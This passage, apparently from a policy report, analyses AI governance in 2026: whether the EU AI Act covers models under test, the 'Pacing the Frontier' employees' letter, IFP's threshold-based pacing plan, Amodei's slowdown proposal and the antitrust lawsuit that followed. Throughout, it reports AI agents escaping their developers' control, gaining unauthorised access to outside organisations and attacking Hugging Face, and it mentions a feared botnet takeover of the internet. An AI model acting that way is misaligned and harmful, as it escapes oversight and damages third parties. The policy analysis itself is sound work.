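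Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI discovered the breach.

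The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

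False or incomplete answers to the Commission's requests can also lead to a fine. If the Commission asked for the records of a training pause, OpenAI would have a legal reason to answer accurately. Officials would still need enough technical skill to notice anything missing from the records.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, revealed in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic received questions because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

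On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal cases would be the first under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

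The Commission has been more orderly than the US government was in its disputes with Anthropic. It reviewed the companies' documents and asked for more before it considered formal action. This gives companies less reason to fear arbitrary punishment, and both replied. The process is also slow. The public learned of the questions nearly three months after OpenAI's disclosure. By then, OpenAI had paused training twice more and released new controls.

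### Whether the law reaches a model still under test

In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the main legal question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is testing them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and both companies' incidents happened during testing.

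The companies' best argument is the plain wording of that exclusion. OpenAI's prototype was never for sale, and it ran the test to learn how dangerous its models were. If the law applied in full to every such test, companies might run fewer of them. Lawmakers had good reason to leave researchers some freedom to build and examine models that nobody outside the laboratory would use.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. One argument for this view is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies. But an accidental escape fits the Act's definition of such testing poorly, since the definition covers what a developer does to gather data outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had intended to keep its models inside.

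A stronger argument concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell. Agents running Sol took part in the attack but did not lead it. If Sol was on the European market by then, OpenAI already had a duty to manage its risks, and the Commission could argue that this duty continued when the company tested Sol with fewer safeguards. The companies might reply that the summer's events came before the Commission's powers began. But the duties were already in force, and the September escape came after those powers began.

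The Act's introductory text also helps the Commission. It exempts some models that companies use only for internal processes, but says models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Courts use such text to interpret a law, although it cannot override the articles.

OpenAI's own reading lies between the two positions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's process for managing systemic risk to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. What happened in July fits that description. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that the law could never apply to such a model, though a company can adopt a wider policy than the law requires.

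The answer matters beyond this incident, because a company could carry out RSI without selling any of the models involved. One research model could build the next, and that model another, with only a much later version reaching customers. If the exclusion covers all the earlier models, the Commission might have no power to ask about them until the work it was worried about was over. Using a model as a company's automated researcher could arguably count as putting it into service. But the Act defines that term partly by use within the European Union, and an American company can run its research in American data centres.

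Even with a ruling in its favour, the Commission would gain little by threatening to remove a model from the European market if the model was never on it. The Commission could still fine the company or threaten to remove its other products, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

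## The July 2026 employees' letter and what pacing would mean

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast the most capable AI advances, without necessarily halting it. The signatories did not define the word. In August the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tried to turn the idea into something a government could act on.

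### A request for brakes, to use later

The signatories argued that leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They said society might need more time to improve security and oversight, but that nobody yet had a way to slow every leading developer at once.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote beside his signature that he did not yet consider the pace dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google expected any attempt at pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but preferred a planned attempt to one that officials improvised in a crisis. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

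Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials, Axios reported.

A copy of the public list from the first evening, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The count reached 1,171 the next day and later 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*. It had passed 1,300 by the time the Institute for Progress published its report.

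Many of the signatories were senior, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, a smaller AI developer. But most employees did not sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The letter was only a day old, so these shares are weak evidence of what everyone else thought.

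OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, which was easy to do because it required nothing of them. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained the same day that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta's chief scientist had just signed the letter.

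### Why they turned to Washington

The signatories said they needed a government involved because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together did not exist. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web.

OpenAI's pauses that summer show that he was partly right. According to Nolan, however, the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could confirm a slowdown was happening and apply the same rules to everyone at once. Geoff Penington of OpenAI also cited antitrust law as an obstacle.

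The letter may have helped a little even without government involvement. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because it would create "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In a stag hunt, where each company is willing to slow down if it expects its rivals to, seeing a rival's chief scientist on a public list could make a company more confident that the rival would slow down too. But most signatories could not commit their employers to anything. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

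PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reported that President Trump rejected calls for greater oversight in September, after Amodei had published a more specific plan for a slowdown. The companies continued to call for limits. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day.

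### Testing the letter's argument

The Institute for Progress (IFP) found three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that automation would bring serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response.

IFP found empirical support for the first claim. The length of software tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months, and a simple METR forecasting model predicted that AI would be able to do more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have given dates around 2028, so "close" could mean two years or six. The evidence was weaker for research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

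It was less clear that automation had sped up progress. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend than their predecessors, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no acceleration as of August. Even full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which came too late for the report, strengthens the case for some acceleration.

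IFP considered the risks plausible but hard to measure. Automation could bring dangerous abilities sooner, leaving less time to build defences, and it could reduce human oversight. It could also concentrate power in a company whose internal models were far ahead of anything the public could use.

On the third claim, IFP objected that "pacing" could mean many different policies, and that whether it was a good idea depended on which one a government chose. IFP still favoured preparing, because if serious harm began while officials had no plan, the public might push them into crude measures such as a ban on new data centres, which would slow dangerous research but also block useful applications.

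### A conditional version of pacing

IFP's own version of pacing is an if-then rule with three steps:

1. Identify the automated R&D activities that are likely to pose severe risks.
2. Set a threshold for each, based on careful analysis.
3. If a developer crosses a threshold, give it incentives to move computing power and staff from that activity to safer uses.

Some of the safer uses would make further automation less dangerous, through research on the models themselves or by strengthening society's defences against threats such as cyberattacks. The rest would spread the benefits of existing AI, by running current models for more customers or building new applications. The rule would require no change until a developer crossed a threshold, so people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could all accept it. Those who expect no intelligence explosion would also expect the rule never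 to apply.

IFP gives examples of possible thresholds without proposing any of them. One is an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, such as RSA or AES. Another is an incident, or a series of them, in which misaligned models do more than a set amount of harm. A third is a certain rate of improvement from one model to the next.

Events soon showed that these thresholds would be hard to draft. In December, outsiders could not tell whether the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic had found would have crossed the first threshold, because the companies kept the details secret. A usable rule would have to state how much computing power an attack can need and still count as practical, and who gets to see the evidence. A threshold based on harm might have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which did limited damage but exposed serious weaknesses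 in OpenAI's controls.

### An example with 100,000 chips

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and the rule applies when a model improves as much in one month as its predecessors did in six. Once the developer crosses that threshold, it reassigns half of the chips and staff working on automated capability research.

| Use of chips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
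| Automated research on more capable models | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Safety research | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Running existing models for customers | 50,000 | 60,000 |

No chip stands idle, and the company can sell more of its existing service. This makes the rule easier to accept than a pause.

The formula from Chan and colleagues roughly estimates how much progress would slow. If half the chips can run half as many AI researchers, and λ is 1.40 as before, progress falls to 0.5^1.40, or about 38%, of its previous speed.

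But the remaining researchers keep improving the software that they themselves run on. With β at 1.01, the growth rate rises with software quality to the power 0.39, so it returns to its old level once the software is about 12 times better. If the software would have doubled in the first 4.5 months without the move, it would have become 12 times better in 12 months. With the move, that takes about 31 months, a delay of roughly a year and a half. To hold the pace down for longer, the developer would have to keep moving chips as its software improved.

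These figures are only as reliable as the estimates behind them, but they fit IFP's expectation that AI could improve much faster than it does today even under IFP's form of pacing. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter because he wanted to slow "a deadly race", might not consider such pacing enough.

### Who would decide that a threshold had been crossed

IFP wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to write guidelines that include thresholds, with public input from the companies and outside experts. Crossing a threshold would trigger "consideration" of a reallocation. The report does not name an official who would decide whether a threshold had been crossed, though it argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate the response.

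The developer would probably know first but would have a reason to delay, especially if it was ahead. CAISI could check the developer's measurements, but in IFP's plan it mainly advises and cannot order a company to move its chips. The president or the Commerce Department might act quickly, but after Commerce's June order, a company might hesitate to report that it had crossed a threshold.

It would be better if Congress settled the consequences in advance. The developer would have to report the measurement, CAISI would confirm it, and the reallocation would follow without a new political decision. This would leave less room for delay or favouritism, but it would also leave officials little freedom to ignore a badly chosen threshold.

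IFP does not go that far. It says companies need not follow the guidelines exactly, and sees the main value in planning together before a crisis. Incentives could still work without a mandate. In the first two-company game described earlier, a large enough reward for slowing down would change a company's choice just as a fine would. The government could, for example, offer cheaper computing power for safety research. But a company that expected to dominate the industry by racing would need a very large reward to slow down.

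### What both sides could do now

IFP set five criteria for measures that governments should take before anyone knows how serious the risk is. Such measures should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risk never appears;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
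- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic would have failed the second test, and a penalty that applied to only one of two companies racing each other could fail the fourth.

IFP made 23 recommendations, including some on verification technology, talks with China and chip export controls. The domestic recommendations that most need both companies and government are about sharing information. IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish information such as how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones and how often people review the work they hand to AI. It does not want the law to require these technical disclosures, and would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave.

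Bills already before Congress covered much of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require reports on internal models that, without prompting, show they can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

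By IFP's reading, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have closed part of that gap, provided it ran from when the first team saw the problem.

Whistleblower protection offers another route for warnings. SB 53 already protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger, and a federal bill from May 2025 would strengthen protection nationwide. An employee could then warn officials about an escaped agent even if managers did not listen, but only if the employee recognised the danger.

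Officials also need people who can understand what companies send them. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and has suggested a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, has proposed $50 million to $100 million. IFP would place some CAISI staff inside the companies, where they could watch major research projects and internal deployments. It would also let CAISI pay for safety work there.

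This plan has a weakness that IFP does not resolve. CAISI would advise on export controls for AI models, and it belongs to the department that used such controls against Anthropic. A company that let CAISI's staff see an embarrassing fault might give the department evidence for an order against it. CAISI's staff might also grow too close to the companies they worked in, though rotating them could reduce that risk.

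### Objections to pacing

IFP takes the downsides of slower progress seriously. More capable AI might bring faster economic growth and new cures, and each month of delay would matter to people waiting for a treatment. The financial stakes are also large. Axios reported that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Moving chips to applications partly addresses these concerns, because today's models still have many unexplored uses, but it does not help where a cure depends on a more capable model. Delaying such a cure is justified only if the delay lowers the chance of a disaster enough, and nobody can yet measure that chance well.

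"Pacing" was vague enough for people with very different aims to sign the same letter. Their comments, which akrolsmir collected, show how widely some of their aims differed.

| Signatory | View |
|---|---|
| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | The world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban |
| Grace Atwood, Anthropic | Slowing down means moving effort to safety, without reducing the pace of research |
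| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |
| Francesca Surraco, Anthropic | Governments should impose binding oversight now |
| Lauren Deason, Meta | The letter's central idea needs much more clarity |

Only 70 people had commented, so the comments are not a survey, but they do show that the 1,300 signatures can't be counted as support for any particular policy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, welcomed the letter but called "pace" a weasel word and wanted the signatories to say that society might need the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed on the substance but thought, probably correctly, that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. A broad coalition for preparing is useful, but it could break up as soon as officials propose an actual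 threshold.

Critics also suspected the companies' motives. The Next Web described a common charge against such letters, that established companies want rules to keep new competitors out. In September, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Altman's remark that OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording gave these suspicions some support.

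Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the letter, rejected this explanation in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026). He wrote that every signatory he knew was sincere, and suspected that critics looked for hidden motives partly because the alternative was disturbing. He is well placed to judge his colleagues' sincerity, but sincere people can still favour rules that suit their employer. The letter contained no rule that anyone could check for such a bias. IFP's thresholds could be checked, and the companies would be among those advising CAISI on where to set them. Officials could guard against self-serving advice by publishing each company's submission and asking independent evaluators to test the proposed thresholds before adopting them.

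## Anthropic's September plan to slow development, and antitrust law

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the leading AI companies to slow down together in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted the slowdown to start now, whereas the July letter had asked for a way to slow down later. But antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing to compete less, makes an agreed slowdown risky, and the Trump administration offered no exemption. Within a week, four customers had sued Anthropic and three of its rivals.

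### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

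Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers would have learned little from the delay. Current models show the failures that researchers need to study. He believed that an extra year or two of this research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted companies to keep training and improving their models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had.

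The plan has two domestic steps, followed by an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. In the first step, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the training process and the finished models.

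Such access would have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype, which pre-release tests would have missed. The team that noticed the first escape might also have told evaluators inside the company about it.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company may have no way to make it act on a warning. Such evaluators can still tell rivals and the public whether the company is keeping its promises, which matters most if the companies are in a stag hunt.

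In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei said some of this coordination would need government support because it was legally difficult.

Anthropic immediately adopted only the first step, admitting evaluators, and called on governments to require it of other companies. This was the easiest step to take alone because it doesn't slow a company down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, reported that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in late September, had encouraged similar steps across the industry.

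### How rivals and the government replied

Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk, who runs Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also responded favourably on the day the essay came out, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Agreeing on a direction was easy when no one had yet proposed how much each company should slow down. ABC News reported that OpenAI also said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went ahead with its own stock market listing.

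The companies disagreed about how much help they needed from the federal government. Amodei wanted it to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but did not think the companies had to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the day after Altman's comments that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

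On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Fortune reported that he has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that companies could slow down voluntarily but should expect neither an antitrust waiver nor a government approval process.

Sacks's answer would leave each company to slow down alone, which the companies said competition prevented them from doing. His answer is also hard to reconcile with VandeHei's report that the National Security Agency was already secretly examining unreleased models and slowing some of them.

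Some critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. In his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic had said in June that it would be good to have the option of a temporary pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei gave little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

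### Why a joint slowdown can look like a cartel

Suppose two companies each sell chatbot subscriptions for $20 a month, and each could release a better model in March. If they compete, a company that waits loses customers to the other, so both release in March. If they agree to wait until September, neither loses customers this way, and subscribers spend six more months paying $20 for an older model. Steelmakers who agree to make less steel harm their customers in a similar way, but through a higher price.

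Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal *per se*, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

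A court that applied the rule of reason might still refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the country and courts could not make an exception for engineers on the ground that it wasn't.

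Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer, so the difference is mainly one of scale. That difference may still persuade a judge if the evidence of danger is good. The cases also differ because engineers could make bridges safer without ending competitive bidding, for instance through building codes, whereas supporters of pacing believe the speed of the race is itself part of the danger.

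The two-company game described earlier helps to explain why antitrust law fits poorly here. Two steelmakers tempted to undercut each other are also in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would earn more if both held back. Antitrust law is designed to keep them there, because their customers benefit from the competition. AI companies racing towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) face the same choice, but if the risk is as serious as they say, their racing endangers everyone else. A judge could not tell a safety pact from a cartel by the agreement alone, and would have to decide how dangerous the race was, which experts disagree about.

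### What companies can do together

The legal risk depends mostly on whether the companies have agreed on anything and whether the agreement limits what they sell. The ratings in this table are approximate because no court has ruled on such arrangements between AI companies.

| Conduct | Example | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral restraint | OpenAI pauses its own training after a model escapes | Low, because there is no agreement |
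| Sharing safety findings | A company tells its rivals how its agents got out | Fairly low, unless the companies also discuss release dates or prices |
| Joint standards | Companies agree on how to test a model for deception | Moderate, and higher if the standard delays releases or shuts out competitors |
| An agreed speed limit | Companies agree on how much better each new model may be | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |

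Sharing safety findings is easier to defend because it can improve what customers get. If Anthropic tells OpenAI about a fault in a common monitoring method, OpenAI can fix its own monitors and still release its next model whenever it likes. But the same conversation could drift into when each company plans to release its model. The companies could reduce this risk by excluding commercial staff and having a lawyer record what they discuss.

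AI companies may not work together on safety even when a court would probably allow it. In March, Felstead argued in Lawfare, a legal publication, that uncertainty about the law discourages such collaboration. A company may spend years in court even if it wins an antitrust case, and if it loses, it pays treble damages, or three times the harm it caused. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

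Joint standards are harder to classify under antitrust law because a technical test can become a limit on output. A standard for measuring deception leaves companies free to decide what to do about the result. If they also agree not to release a model that fails, the standard limits what reaches the market. A court might accept this if the test were objective and open to any competitor, but the companies would have to explain why each could not set its own release rule.

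Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would combine several of these elements. Companies would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and tell the other companies, which would pause work on similar models. Work would resume once researchers had dealt with the danger and the models met agreed safety thresholds.

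The plan carries little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but far more if the companies formally agree to pause. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. The companies would not have promised each other anything directly, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement.

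Amodei's evaluators could raise the same problem if one organisation worked inside several companies. The arrangement would probably be legal if the evaluators only observed and reported. The legal risk would grow if each company promised to slow down whenever the evaluators told it that a rival had slowed down.

The features that would make a pause work are therefore the ones that create the most antitrust risk. A company is more likely to slow down if its rivals have made a firm commitment, if someone checks that they are keeping it and if cheating has consequences. But a plaintiff could use each of these as evidence that the companies had an agreement. A vague understanding would be harder to challenge in court, but companies could break it more easily.

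### The lawsuit against four AI companies

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the four companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They want treble damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

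Their theory of harm is that subscribers pay for a service that competition keeps improving, so slower improvement makes a subscription worth less. Damages could be large even if no single customer noticed much difference. To use invented figures, if a slowdown made each subscription worth $2 less a month for six months, each subscriber would lose $12. Ten million subscribers would lose $120 million, and treble damages would bring that to $360 million.

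The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, his rivals' praise was the acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work was the confirmation. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not claim the companies' safety concerns are fake.

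The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver against him. In their view, he asked because the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision to go ahead without an exemption shows that they intended to coordinate. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, but a cautious lawyer who read the complaint could advise a company not to admit that it needs an exemption. The government would then hear less about which safety measures the law prevents.

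Public statements can prove an illegal agreement, so making them openly does not by itself protect the companies. But these companies' statements show agreement on a general aim more clearly than on a limit. Altman's firmest promise was to admit evaluators, which does not restrict what OpenAI sells. The companies could argue that each reached the same view independently after the summer's incidents. The plaintiffs would need to show more than similar behaviour. Lehane's remark may help them most, depending on what the joint work covered. Sharing test results would be much easier to defend than discussing release schedules.

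It may also be hard to prove that subscribers lost anything. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready by November and Anthropic had Fable 5.2, and METR found in October that Anthropic's rate of progress was well above its historical rate. Progress might have been even faster without the September statements, but the plaintiffs would have to show how much faster. A court order against a future slowdown would not depend on that calculation in the same way.

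The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also believes AI could escape human control. He told the Associated Press that the danger comes from leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. On this view, the solution is public law, which Amodei also says he wants. Fortune reported that the companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment the day after the filing. No public report of a ruling had appeared by early December.

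### Whether limits would protect the leading companies

Before Amodei wrote about pacing, critics had already accused him of trying to protect Anthropic's position. When he called in June for the government to be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted he would be accused of wanting to lock in Anthropic's dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this accusation with an analogy to drug companies that design an approval process so expensive that makers of cheap generic drugs can't enter the market. It says restrictions on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, are the first part of Amodei's safety plan.

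The cost of safety rules can favour large companies. If outside evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Anthropic responds that it tries to write proposals that burden frontier companies and spare smaller ones. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, applies its heaviest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

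Such an exemption helps start-ups but not the large companies just behind the leaders, for whom the form of the limit matters more. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and no company may improve its models faster than a set rate. The follower can't catch up by working faster, so the leader keeps its advantage for as long as the limit lasts. If the rule instead sets a ceiling that nobody may pass until safeguards are ready, the follower can catch up while the leader waits.

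Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress, and wrote that a coordinated strategy would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage makes the plan easier for a leading company to accept, which may be the only way to get such a plan started. It also makes the plan weaker evidence that Anthropic would put safety before its own position. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but did not trust the industry to restrain itself. Whatever its motives, a company that would keep its lead under a rate limit should not be the one to choose between a rate limit and a ceiling.

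Others are more suspicious of the request for an antitrust waiver than of the safety limits. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without a waiver. Altman agrees that talks need not wait for one, though for quite different reasons. If that is right, a broad waiver would mostly help companies do things that have little to do with safety.

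### Ways to make coordination legal

Altman is right that companies can do a lot without an antitrust exemption. Each can admit evaluators, pause its own training and publish what it finds. They can also jointly ask the government for new rules, since US courts protect joint lobbying. These steps might be enough if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to slow down as long as the others do, because credible reports that one company has slowed down could persuade another to do the same without any agreement. They would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by continuing even if the others slow down.

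Official guidance would be the quickest form of help. By June the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share federal antitrust enforcement, had opened a public inquiry into guidelines for collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants the agencies to explain when a court should weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it automatically. Such guidance would reassure companies that share test results, but it cannot stop private lawsuits. The *Buist* plaintiffs could have sued even if federal officials had promised not to act against the companies. The waiver Amodei requested would not stop private lawsuits either if it came from those officials alone.

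Only Congress could remove that risk, by passing an exemption from both federal and state antitrust laws. The exemption could cover only named safety subjects, require a government observer and public records of meetings, and expire after a few years. But it would only allow companies to agree. If their agreement carried no penalty for breaking it, a company in the prisoner's dilemma would still have a reason to cheat.

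A government-convened body could supply some of the missing supervision. Axios reported in July that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman each had a different kind of body in mind. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the first day to block an AI model. Hassabis proposed a standards body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Altman suggested an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

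An official's presence does not by itself make an agreement lawful, however. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February, could help. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would work. But the president would have to want such an agreement, and companies would have to trust officials who had recently used other powers against one of them.

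Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that a US antitrust waiver would not settle whether the plan is legal in Europe. The EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development, wording that describes a speed limit on AI development even more closely than the Sherman Act does.

A legal requirement would address both the antitrust problem and the incentive to cheat. If a law required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals, and the government could fine any company that continued. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, but in June he saw no sign that Congress was about to adopt it. Lawmakers would have to choose a threshold that officials could measure and that the leading companies had not simply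 designed for themselves.

Amodei moved towards this solution in his November essay, which outlined a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI) and pace frontier development more generally. Anthropic took first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but a rival that ignored them would face no penalty until Congress passed such a law.

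## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

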